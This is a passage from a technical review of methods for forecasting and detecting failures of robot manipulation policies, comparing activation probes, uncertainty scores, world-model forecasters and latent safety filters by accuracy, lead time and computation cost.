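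However, these figures do not show that the probe would work on a new run. The training and test runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the rectangle's placement depended only on the seed, the task, the run number and the step. A test run may have been a near copy of a training run, so the probe could have scored well by recognizing a particular moment in a particular run. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and call the result retrospective separability, not prediction. A proper test would need new starting positions or new seeds.

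The probe may also be detecting how far the task had progressed rather than a coming failure, because the positive steps come just before a stall, a drop or the time limit. Detecting the rectangle could not by itself explain the probe's success, since every step in the comparison came from a run with one.

The definition of a stall is also a problem, because the program reports a stall when the distance to the target has hardly shrunk over the previous 25 steps, but the positive window covers only the last 15. In every run that ended in a stall, the arm had therefore already made almost no progress for ten steps when the window began, so the probe detects an error that is already under way. The window comes before the event only for drops and wrong grasps.

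Mahato and Ren also applied the layer-16 probe, without retraining, to runs in which the camera image was shifted. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. The simpler monitor reached 0.635, and when the comparison included successful runs, it did slightly better than the probe (0.731 against 0.725). Much of the probe's advantage was therefore specific to the runs with the rectangle. A third disturbance, changed colours, produced no failures in 100 runs. This is odd because the same policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images, which suggests that the records need checking.

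They set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of steps exceeded in runs with unaltered images, and required two consecutive steps above it for a warning. The layer-16 probe still gave 3.32 separate warnings per run, the fewest of any monitor they tried. The threshold rule makes frequent warnings likely with any monitor. Some warnings may also have been correct, since the policy often failed without any disturbance, so 3.32 may overstate the number of false alarms per run.

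Most of the layer-16 probe's lead time in the appendix probably comes from alarms unrelated to the eventual failure. In runs with the rectangle, where the robot paused at each warning, the probe's warnings came 182 steps before failure on average. But it raised about ten warnings per run, and its training target covered only the last 20 steps. The layer-10 probe, which was close to chance in these runs (an AUROC of 0.557), had a longer lead of 335 steps, and the simpler monitors had leads of 375 to 430. Frequent alarms at random times would produce the same pattern.

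### A detector for new tasks

Gu and colleagues addressed the problem of reused tasks by testing their detector, SAFE, on tasks absent from its training data. SAFE reads the activations of the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into an action. One version, SAFE-LSTM, is a small recurrent network. The other, SAFE-MLP, converts the activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds up these numbers over the run.

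Both versions learn from successful and failed runs. In simulation, Gu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of each VLA on LIBERO-10 and held out three of the ten tasks. On a real robot arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and again held out three. At each moment in a run, the alarm threshold equals the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin. Conformal calibration sets this margin to limit the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

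On new tasks in simulation, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78. The best method without a trained detector reached 0.74. It compares the distances from the current activations to stored activations from successful and failed runs. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP's AUROC was 0.87 for familiar tasks but 0.64 for new ones. Gu and colleagues compared all LIBERO runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest run, to keep a step counter from scoring well as one did on the RESCUE data.

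"SAFE: Multitask Failure Detection for Vision-Language-Action Models" argues that these models (VLAs) have a general internal representation of failure. In a plot of π0-FAST's activations, failed runs from different tasks gather in the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". But π0-FAST usually failed in the LIBERO simulations by moving the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. The shared region may therefore partly represent the arm's absence from the image, an error that has already happened. On the real arm, where failures were more varied, the plot shows no clear separation.

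Whether SAFE warns in advance depends on when a failure is taken to begin. Annotators watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that mark. But the annotators placed the mark a few seconds into a freeze or after several missed grasps, so an alarm before the mark can still come after the first error. In the examples Gu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm follows a missed grasp, a slipping object or a freeze.

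SAFE-MLP does appear to forecast failures in one setting, π0-FAST in LIBERO, where it flagged 40% of them after the first step, when the arm had barely moved. No error had yet occurred, so its score must have reflected a difficult task or starting scene. This could help someone decide whether to let the robot begin, but a table of past success rates might do the same for familiar tasks. The false-alarm rate on new tasks was also above the intended limit in this setting.

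### Which steps of a failed run are failing

SAFE's training labels apply to whole runs, so every step of a failed run counts as failing, including those before anything went wrong. This saves researchers from marking each error by hand, but it makes many labels wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to find the first irreversible mistake in videos of failed LIBERO-10 runs. On average, the mistake came 40% of the way through for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, another VLA, so nearly half of the steps labeled as failing were normal.

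Their alternative still uses only whole-run labels, but it assumes that a failed run contains at least one telling step without specifying which. Training compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one, using the penalty

$$\max\!\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

where *m* is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a penalty of 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the first peak and lowering the second, and leaves the other steps alone. A second penalty finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. The detector itself is a small recurrent network that reads the VLA's activations.

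With the same network, using this method instead of applying whole-run labels to every step raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The improvement over SAFE-MLP was smaller, at four to five points averaged over familiar and new tasks. Whole-run labels evidently do less harm in SAFE-MLP's design than in the version Park and colleagues built for comparison.

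The new detector also did better on a real robot arm. On held-out tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.91 for moving cubes and 0.97 for kitchen objects, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE-MLP. Each test used 40 runs of one task.

Park and colleagues measured the time between the alarms and GPT-5.2's marks as a percentage of the run's length. On new tasks, their detector's alarms came 1.9% before the mark for OpenVLA and 5.2% before it for π0, while SAFE-MLP's came 27.2% and 5.2% after it, respectively. Gu and colleagues had found early alarms. The marks may explain the difference, since every detector looks earlier if the annotator waits a few seconds before marking.

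A lead of 0.019 is about ten steps in a 500-step run. Four people checked a sample of GPT-5.2's marks and agreed with about 91% of them, but they saw each mark before judging it and accepted small offsets, possibly as large as ten steps. The averages also leave out missed failures, and the thresholds allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. The safest reading is that this detector reacts at about the moment of the mistake, whereas SAFE-MLP often reacts well after it.

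A different experiment gives better evidence that the score contains information about what comes next. At each decision, π0 generated several action sequences, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, though Park and colleagues give no margin of error for the gain. If the gain is real, the score must distinguish better from worse actions before the robot performs them.

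### Learning from successes alone

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful demonstrations to avoid having to record failures. The policies it monitors are smaller than VLAs, and each performs a single task.

Xu and colleagues' best score, logpZO, uses the policy's current observation, which consists of features extracted from the camera images and the robot's state. A network learns to transform observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. New observations that resemble the demonstrations also become ordinary noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to land unusually far from the centre of the distribution. The failure score is the squared distance from that centre. The threshold is a conformal band that varies over the run, which Xu and colleagues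 used before SAFE did.

They tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use whichever of their candidate scores did best in each setting, so a score chosen in advance would do somewhat worse.

On average, the fastest scores raised the alarm before a successful run would normally have finished. That is early enough to save time, but the alarm did not necessarily come before the error. In the examples from Xu and colleagues, the score detects an error already under way, jumping when a part slips from the gripper, when both arms drop a hammer, or when a fold of the towel fails.

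Unfamiliar conditions can also cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues swapped the usual white or grey towel for a green one, or started with a crumpled towel, thresholds set under the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such runs yet. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

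### Uncertainty about the next action

A policy's uncertainty about its actions might help distinguish harmless novelty from impending failure. For a VLA that produces actions as tokens, the simplest measure is the probability it assigns to each chosen token. This works poorly for OpenVLA. Gu and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54, and Park and colleagues found balanced accuracies close to 0.5. Some token measures did better for π0-FAST, with AUROCs of up to 0.69 on new tasks. Token probabilities can't reveal a failure when the policy assigns high probability to the wrong action.

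Other policies generate actions from random noise, so researchers can sample several actions for the same observation and compare them. The variance of the samples can be misleading, because a task may have two equally good solutions. Suppose five of ten samples move the hand 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and five move it 10 centimetres to the right. Their variance is 100 square centimetres, although both plans are clear. If the ten samples instead spread evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, the variance is only 33 square centimetres, but the samples show no clear plan and most head towards the obstacle.

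Entropy is the more useful measure. It uses the same formula as spectral entropy, but with the share of samples in each small interval of space instead of the share of power at each frequency. With 2-centimetre intervals, the two clear plans have an entropy of 0.69 and the scattered samples 2.30. Policies of this type usually plan a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. Römer and colleagues add up the entropy at each step of the chunk to get the action-chunk entropy.

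FIPER combines this action-uncertainty score with a novelty score. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, using the policy's encoded observations from successful runs as input. Its error is larger on unfamiliar observations, so the error serves as the novelty score. FIPER sums each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

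It needs no failures for training or calibration, only 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. Römer and colleagues caused many of the test failures by changing the scene, for example with blocks of a different size. The table gives averages over all five tasks, with detection time as a share of the maximum run length:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Detection time |
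|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate limit at each step | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | One conformal limit | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | Separate limit at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score | One conformal limit | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Requiring both scores removes many false alarms. The first row, the version that Römer and colleagues recommend, has a balanced accuracy of 0.78 but still interrupts about a third of successful runs. Its separate limits at each step do not guarantee a false-alarm rate for the whole run. The conformal thresholds do, with an intended rate of 1% to 10%, but the actual rates were higher, probably because the guarantee does not cover altered scenes. Römer and colleagues also picked the window length and threshold type that gave the best results on the same tasks, so the first row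 may overstate how well the method works.

Each score alone was faster but less accurate than the two combined. Balanced accuracy was 0.67 for novelty and 0.74 for entropy, and detection times were 0.18 and 0.25. An alarm 30% of the way through a run comes well before the time limit. But Römer and colleagues did not measure when each error began, so it is unclear how many alarms came before the error. In altered scenes, the novelty is also present from the start, before the policy has made an error.

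Action-chunk entropy was less successful in Park and colleagues' tests on VLAs. Its balanced accuracy on new tasks was about 0.6 for both OpenVLA and π0. They tested it without the novelty score and used one detector for many tasks, which is harder than calibrating a detector for each task.

### Changes of plan in the first quarter

Sampling many actions takes time that a large VLA may not have. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the plan that the policy produces anyway. Suppose each chunk covers 16 steps and the robot carries out 8 before planning again. The last 8 steps of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, and the difference between them shows how much the policy has changed its mind:

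$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D} \sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1} \lVert a_{t+i \mid t-s} - a_{t+i \mid t} \rVert^2$$

TCE stands for temporal consistency error. *H* is the length of a chunk, *s* is the number of steps the robot carries out before replanning, *D* is the number of values in each action, and *a* with subscript *t*+*i* | *t* is the action planned at time *t* for time *t*+*i*. OpenVLA plans only one step at a time, so the formula compares its consecutive actions. The second signal is the overall size of the planned commands, which tends to grow when the robot makes large corrections.

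A small recurrent network combines the two signals with the elapsed time and the encoded task description. It learns from successful and failed runs with whole-run labels, which Park and colleagues criticize. The threshold is a single conformal limit on the highest score so far.

The most informative test uses only the first quarter of each run. These are the AUROCs on new tasks in two simulated benchmarks. STAC-Single measures the disagreement between overlapping plans without training on failures:

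| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.738 | 0.679 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa (single-stage tasks) | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.660 |

In Park and colleagues' study, the first irreversible mistake in failed LIBERO-10 runs was marked, on average, 40% to 48% of the way through. A detector that sees only the first quarter of a run therefore sees mostly steps before the mistake. Its AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 are too low for a reliable alarm, but they are some of the best evidence that robot policies show signs of trouble before they make a mistake.

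Part of this may reflect how hard the task is. In GR00T tests on five task categories, the average AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.67 when the network had no task description, so about a third of its advantage over chance depended on that description. The comparison may also favour failed runs slightly. If the first quarter means a quarter of each run's own length, a failed run that lasts until the time limit gives the detector more steps to reach a high score.

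Huang and colleagues also tested versions of SAFE that train each prediction towards later predictions instead of labelling every step with the final outcome. On new tasks, these versions had an average first-quarter AUROC of 0.62, no better than the original versions' 0.62 and 0.65. More careful labels may help a detector recognize errors promptly without helping it predict them.

The ActProbe detector trained on simulated GR00T runs was tested, without retraining, on a real humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed run or raised none in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 runs, SAFE-MLP in 5 and STAC-Single in 1. The better of two trivial strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been correct in at least 12, so none of the three detectors was useful on this robot without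 new training or calibration.

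## Warnings from a learned model of the future

A monitor that predicts what a planned motion will do could warn of failure earlier than detectors such as SAFE and FIPER, which respond to signs that something is already unusual. For example, a robot arm may be about to close its gripper slightly off-centre on a cup and knock it over. The camera images look normal and the policy has not changed its plan, so these detectors may not react until the cup moves.

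An unusual reading is a sign that something is abnormal now. It can come before a failure, as when a cracked propeller vibrates before it breaks, but it doesn't show which action would help. A forecast is a prediction that a particular plan will end badly, so the robot can test another plan in the same way.

A monitor can get both symptoms and forecasts of failure from a world model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, lists four scores. Three are closer to symptoms: how ordinary the motion looks to a video model, how far the predicted state is from the one later observed, and how uncertain the model is. The fourth, the reachability value, is a forecast because it estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.

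### From camera images to a forecast

Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built a monitor for the moment before a grasp. Their arm runs on ACT, a policy that plans its actions in chunks, so the plan already contains the closing of the gripper half a second before it happens. At that point, the monitor takes three steps:

1. It encodes the present. A pretrained image network turns the views from three cameras into one vector of 384 numbers, the latent state.
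2. It rolls the plan forward. A second network takes the last three latent states and the next planned action and predicts the next latent state. It does this 30 times, feeding its own predictions back in, until it reaches a point half a second after the gripper closes.
3. It scores the result. A logistic probe turns the last predicted state into a probability of failure.

The prediction network learns from unlabelled recordings of the robot by comparing its predictions with what the cameras recorded next. Only the probe needs labels, which come from about 250 grasps per object. The monitor also doesn't need to generate images, because the network predicts latent states.

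ContactGuard runs outside the controller and receives only camera images and planned actions, so it could monitor a conventional planner just as well. Its latent states are part of the monitor, not the controller.

Zheng and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 live grasps of each of four objects. Whenever it raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then carried on, so the researchers could tell false alarms from correct ones, unlike in the trials with the real Digit robot. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs:

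| Object | Current state | Current state and planned actions | Predicted state | Failures caught | Good grasps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 | 88% | 8% |
| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 100% | 25% |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 | 86% | 11% |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 | 76% | 4% |

The predicted state was more informative than the current one for every object. For the box and the towel, however, a simple classifier that saw the current state and the planned actions did almost as well without predicting future states. The predicted risk also depends on the planned actions. Replacing the planned actions of a successful grasp with those of a failed one, while keeping the images the same, raised the predicted risk in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object.

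The calculation takes 22 milliseconds and the response is only to leave the gripper open, so most of the half second is usable lead time if the arm can stop quickly.

### Forecasts and symptoms side by side

A grasp is a favourable case because the monitor can be given the timing of the critical moment in advance. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared a symptom detector with a forecaster over whole runs. The detector estimates risk from the current camera images. The forecaster predicts the detector's latent state after the next planned actions and passes that prediction to the same scoring layer.

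The forecaster detected failures only slightly earlier than the detector. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the average detection time was 0.41 of the run for the forecaster and 0.45 for the detector, counting each missed failure as 1. With π0, both were about 0.46. Predicting further ahead did not help the π0 forecaster, whose detection time was 0.46 when it predicted one step ahead and 0.48 when it predicted 30.

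One reason may be that OpenVLA plans a single action at a time, so its forecaster can predict only one step ahead. Another is that the detector is partly a forecaster itself. Liu and colleagues trained it on a target that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end, so it learned to recognize situations early in a run that often lead to failure.

The two scores worked better together. When either score crossing its threshold raised an alarm, the average warning came about 43 steps before the first error for OpenVLA (8.1% of the run) and about 24 steps before it for π0 (4.5%). The published figures imply that the OpenVLA monitor caught 81% of failures but also interrupted about 27% of successful runs. The π0 monitor caught 78% of failures and interrupted only about 5% of successful runs, which makes its result more impressive despite the shorter lead.

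Both leads depend on when the error began, which a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged from images. The reported figures imply that it placed the start of the error about a quarter of the way through the run on average, at least in the failures that the monitor caught. In the study by Park and colleagues, GPT-5.2 placed it later, at 40% to 48%. The two studies used different recorded runs, but the gap between the two models' estimates is larger than either lead.

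### When no action can help any more

When a model predicts that one plan will fail, another plan might still succeed. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute the latent states from which the robot can still avoid failure. They call the resulting monitor and backup controller a Latent Safety Filter.

They start by labelling images in which the failure has visibly happened, such as sweets lying on the table. From these, a classifier ℓ learns to give failed latent states a negative score and all others a positive one. The value of a latent state *z* then combines its own score with the best that the robot can achieve from there:

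$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, \ell(z),\; \max_{a} \, \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right] \right\}$$

Here *a* is an action and *z′* is the next latent state that the world model predicts. Suppose a block has begun to tip but has not fallen yet, so the classifier scores this state 0.5. If even the best action leads to a state with a score of 0.2 and then to one with −0.3, *V* is −0.3, and the robot can no longer prevent the fall. If some action kept every later score at 0.4 or above, *V* would be at least 0.4.

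The latent space is too large to calculate *V* exactly, so reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates it. The same training produces a safety policy, which picks the action that keeps *V* as high as possible. During operation, the world model predicts the result of each action the ordinary policy proposes. If the value of the predicted state is above a threshold, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

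The last recoverable moment is when *V* falls below zero. *PREFAIL* and *RESCUE* located this moment afterwards by replaying failures, whereas *V* estimates it during the run, assuming the best response the safety policy can find.

An alarm at the moment when *V* turns negative is therefore too late by definition. In one simulated sequence, two blocks began to wobble and *V* turned negative at step 14, and the classifier registered the fall at step 28. That 14-step lead was unusable because nothing the robot did after step 14 could have saved the blocks. For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold above zero, at 0.4 in this simulation and 0.3 on a real robot. How much warning time these thresholds give depends on how fast *V* is falling.

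In the first of the filter's three test tasks, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle. This problem is simple enough to solve exactly, so the filter's answers could be checked. The filter misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a version that received the car's exact position instead of images. The published F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.984 for detecting safe states; the same results give 0.948 for detecting unsafe ones. The safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states where doing so was possible.

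In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. The ordinary policy in this task chose its actions using the same world model as the filter, so the warning did come from inside the controller.

In the third task, a real arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag from the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. These results are good evidence that many warnings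 left enough time to act, although the researchers did not measure how much time.

### Runs of thousands of steps

Labelling images works less well when a failure is not visible in any single image. An object on a table is normal before a grasp, but after the arm has lifted, it means the grasp missed. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore label each run only by its final outcome. They start from V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model with an image encoder trained on internet video. They keep the encoder and train a new prediction network on recordings of the robot. A small transformer then computes a failure score from the sequence of predicted states so far.

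In simulation, they tested it on three sets of tasks of increasing length. LIBERO-Long is another name for LIBERO-10. The table compares Foresight with the best of five other detectors, among them SAFE and FAIL-Detect, on each measure:

| Tasks and policy | Average steps | AUROC: Foresight | AUROC: best other | Balanced accuracy: Foresight | Balanced accuracy: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
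| LIBERO-Long, π0-FAST | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long, π0-FAST | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, modified π0.5 | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Foresight's advantage is clearest on BEHAVIOR-1K's household tasks. On real robot arms running ACT, π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.93.

None of these figures measures how early the alarms came. The AUROC uses the highest score from the whole run, so an alarm in the last second counts as much as one at the start. Zhang and colleagues report no average detection time. They show examples in which the alarm came before the run ended, including one where the robot dropped a book, but that alarm could still have come after the drop.

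Another result suggests that Foresight mostly detects errors that have already happened. Replacing the transformer with a network that receives only one predicted state at a time lowered the AUROC on the real arms to between 0.50 and 0.59, so the forecast for the next few actions was almost useless without the history of the run.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model only on successful runs. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state, and the width of that distribution serves as the warning score. A wider distribution means a less familiar situation. Although the score comes from a prediction, it measures how unfamiliar the present situation is, not whether the plan will fail.

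The test used a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre, where the usual failure is a dropped cable. The detector classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for logpZO, the score from FAIL-Detect. With only 16 test runs, that difference is less than half a run. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the experiment does not test failures of a learned controller.

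In one failed run, the uncertainty rose quickly before the grippers dropped the cable. But it had also risen during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable, none of which was a failure. Such attempts were rare in the training data, and that alone may have raised the uncertainty.

### Forecasts from the policy's own latent state

A policy already encodes its camera images as a latent state, so a monitor may not need a separate encoder. The forecaster in *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) receives only this latent state and the planned actions. It depends more directly on the controller's internal signals than the other monitors in this section do.

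A large vision-language model processed recordings of simulated runs, along with the exact positions of the objects. For every chunk of actions, it wrote a short description of the result and a verdict, which was negative if the robot stalled, moved erratically or headed for failure. A smaller language model then learned to predict the description and verdict without using images. During operation, the policy proposes five chunks, and the robot carries out one with a positive verdict. If all five verdicts are negative, it still carries out one of the chunks.

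With the larger of two versions, the success rate rose on seven of eight sets of tasks. In a simulated football task it rose from 65% to 80%, but that is only three more successes in 20 episodes. The rise on LIBERO-10, from 64% to 74%, is more convincing because it covers ten tasks. On the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, the rate fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.5%. When Pappa and colleagues varied how readily the system rejected plans on LIBERO-90, moderate rejection raised success by 1.7% and heavy rejection lowered it by 4.4%, because the system threw out too many good plans.

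The reported accuracy of the verdicts averages 91.4% for the three single-task policies and 88.5% over all eight sets.

They also argue that the policy's latent state and planned actions contain as much information about the outcome as the images do, but their evidence is weaker. The forecaster often described outcomes better than general-purpose models that saw the images, but it had trained on the robot's own runs, while those models had received at most three examples. A fair test would train the same forecaster on images.

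### Unfamiliar states, slow computation and changed plans

A world model can predict only what resembles its training data. Nakamura and colleagues replayed one unsafe lifting motion with bags absent from their filter's training data. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours, but not from two of the three kinds of M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and they probably looked like the training bags but moved differently. With one of those two kinds, the filter intervened before the spill but failed to prevent it.

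Gaps in the data can also cause false alarms. When the researchers trained the car's world model on recordings without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses the missed failures by also treating a planned step as unsafe when the world model is too uncertain about its result. This is sensible if a spill would be serious, but uncertainty can also rise during harmless actions, as it did in the abandoned cable grabs. ReAP is also less accurate on new tasks. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.68 on three tasks absent from its training data, compared with 0.77 on familiar ones.

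Computing a forecast uses up part of the lead time. These are the published times per check, measured on different graphics processors:

| Monitor | Time per check |
|---|---|
| ReAP, detector | 10 ms |
| ReAP, forecaster | 14 ms, after 67 ms for the policy |
| ContactGuard | 22 ms |
| Foresight | 184 ms |
| Describe-Then-Act | 260 or 380 ms, depending on model size |
| Forewarn, an earlier method with a visual world model | 3,700 ms |

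A quarter-second delay is usually acceptable for an arm above a table, but not for a humanoid in the middle of a flip. The fall predictor for front flips had a mean lead time of only 0.42 seconds, and a single Foresight calculation would take more than 40% of that. Foresight also runs only once per chunk of actions, so trouble that starts just after a check goes unnoticed until the next one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may rule out fast, agile tasks.

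The policy may also change its plan. In the LIBERO tests of Foresight, π0-FAST planned ten actions at a time but carried out only five before planning again. A forecast based on all ten includes five that the robot may never perform. If the predicted failure falls within those last five, the policy may correct itself in time, which would make the alarm false.

Recovery from mistakes causes a similar problem over longer periods. When Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on runs of ACT and tested it on π0.5, the AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.94 when they trained it on π0.5 and tested it on ACT. They suggest that ACT tends to fail once it misses the first object, whereas π0.5 may pick up the second object and then return for the first. A detector trained only on ACT would treat the first miss as the start of a failure.

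A Latent Safety Filter is less affected by changes in the policy's plan because it uses only the next planned action and then assumes the best possible response. However, it warns later, because it reacts only when almost every plan would fail.

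## Internal signals compared with monitoring the observable state

Probes and world models take more work to build than a network trained on ordinary sensor readings and commands. They should outperform such a network to justify that work, but researchers have often compared them with weaker baselines. Van Beers and colleagues compared AC1 with the pole's average angle error, and they used the drone's tilt to judge how early C-BeFore's alarms came. Mahato and Ren compared their OpenVLA probe with action disagreement, which did no better than chance. A simple argument suggests that an internal signal has no advantage over a good enough monitor of the observations.

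### Why internal signals should have no advantage

Take a deterministic policy without memory, which always gives the same command for the same observation. Let *o*ₜ be the observation at step *t*, *h*ₜ the network's activations and *s*ₜ a warning signal computed from them. Then

$$h_t = f(o_t), \qquad s_t = g(h_t) = g(f(o_t))$$

where *f* is the part of the network that produces the activations and *g* is the formula for the signal. A threshold on *s*ₜ is therefore also a rule about the observation. An outside monitor with a copy of *f* and *g* could raise the same alarms at the same steps, and the best possible monitor of the observations must do at least as well as that copy. In terms of probability,

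$$P(\text{failure} \mid o_t, h_t) = P(\text{failure} \mid o_t)$$

because anyone who has the observation and the network can work out the activations.

The same applies to a matrix computed from the state alone, such as the one Li and Maulik calculate for a pendulum's encoded commands. Suppose, for illustration, that its spectral radius is 0.7 + 0.1|ω|, where |ω| is the pendulum's speed in radians per second. The radius exceeds 1 exactly when the speed exceeds 3. If the speed rises by 4 radians per second every second, an alarm triggered when the radius exceeds 1 goes off half a second before a speed alarm with a limit of 5, but at the same time as one with a limit of 3.

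Such a matrix also cannot reveal damage until the damage changes the pendulum's motion. If a bearing wears out, the network still computes the same matrix for the same angle and speed, even though the pendulum now responds differently.

### Where the argument's assumptions fail

A monitor may receive less information than the policy does. When the salad dressing was missing from the *LIBERO-PRO* scene, the arm's joint angles looked like those of a normal reach, so only a monitor with access to the camera images or to activations computed from them could have detected the problem.

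In *VLA-Corrector*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to recognize risky moments in LIBERO tasks from camera images, the robot's own sensor readings and its executed actions, without using the policy's activations. Its F1 score was 58.6% with sensor readings and actions alone, and adding images raised it to 74.4%. Images alone gave 68.0%. The image input was very coarse, mostly average colours in a 4 × 4 grid. These scores do not measure early warning, because the training labels count steps as risky up to ten steps after an error as well as up to ten before it.

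The same network's F1 score fell to 59.3% when it received only the current sample instead of eight recent ones. A policy with memory may therefore have activations that predict failure better than any single observation does. The argument still holds if the monitor records the same history, but that history can be large. The RAPTOR policy receives 22 numbers per step, or 22,000 over ten seconds at 100 steps per second, whereas its hidden state has only 16.

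The difference in size matters because a real monitor may have only 30 recorded failures to learn from, rather than the unlimited examples assumed for the "best possible monitor" in the argument. A simple probe can learn from the 16 hidden numbers with far fewer examples than a network needs to find the same pattern in 22,000 numbers. This is probably the main practical advantage of internal signals, and it should shrink as researchers record more failures.

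Policies that sample their commands add randomness that the observation does not contain. If a drone's policy happens to sample a sharp left turn, the command changes immediately, but the drone's position changes only after the motors respond. When a robot arm's policy plans a chunk of actions, a bad plan may exist half a second or more before the arm carries it out. An outside monitor can also have this information if it receives the commands and plans. Action entropy, however, measures the spread of possible actions, which depends only on the observation and any memory the policy has, so it gives no advantage over an ideal monitor with the same history.

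A monitor with a copy of the network can also compute what the policy would do in states the robot has not reached. For example, while a hovering drone is tilted only 20°, the monitor could check whether the policy would still correct a tilt of 40°. For a pendulum, engineers could check every combination of 100 angles and 100 speeds in advance and turn the results into ordinary limits on the state. With 22 inputs and ten values for each, the 10²² combinations are too many to check in advance, so the monitor would have to check nearby states during operation. These checks show how the controller would act, but predicting a failure also requires predicting how the robot will respond.

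Finally, the argument assumes that the network stays the same. If a memory error corrupts its weights, or someone installs a badly trained version, the same observation produces different activations. A monitor of the activations could detect the fault directly, while a monitor of the observations could detect it only after it affected them.

With a fixed, deterministic policy, an internal signal cannot respond to a problem before the observations contain some trace of it. But it can respond before the tilt crosses a particular limit, or before a monitor that has fewer sensors or a shorter memory. Only random choices and faults inside the controller can produce a warning before the observations show any trace of the problem.

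### A direct test with a driving planner

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether activations add anything to the information an outside monitor already has. They used VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images, and ran it on recordings of human drivers. One monitor received 512 of VAD's activations. A second received only 24 numbers: nine for the car's motion, three for the driving instruction (such as "turn left") and twelve for the planned path. A third received both sets.

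The results are AUROCs for several definitions of failure:

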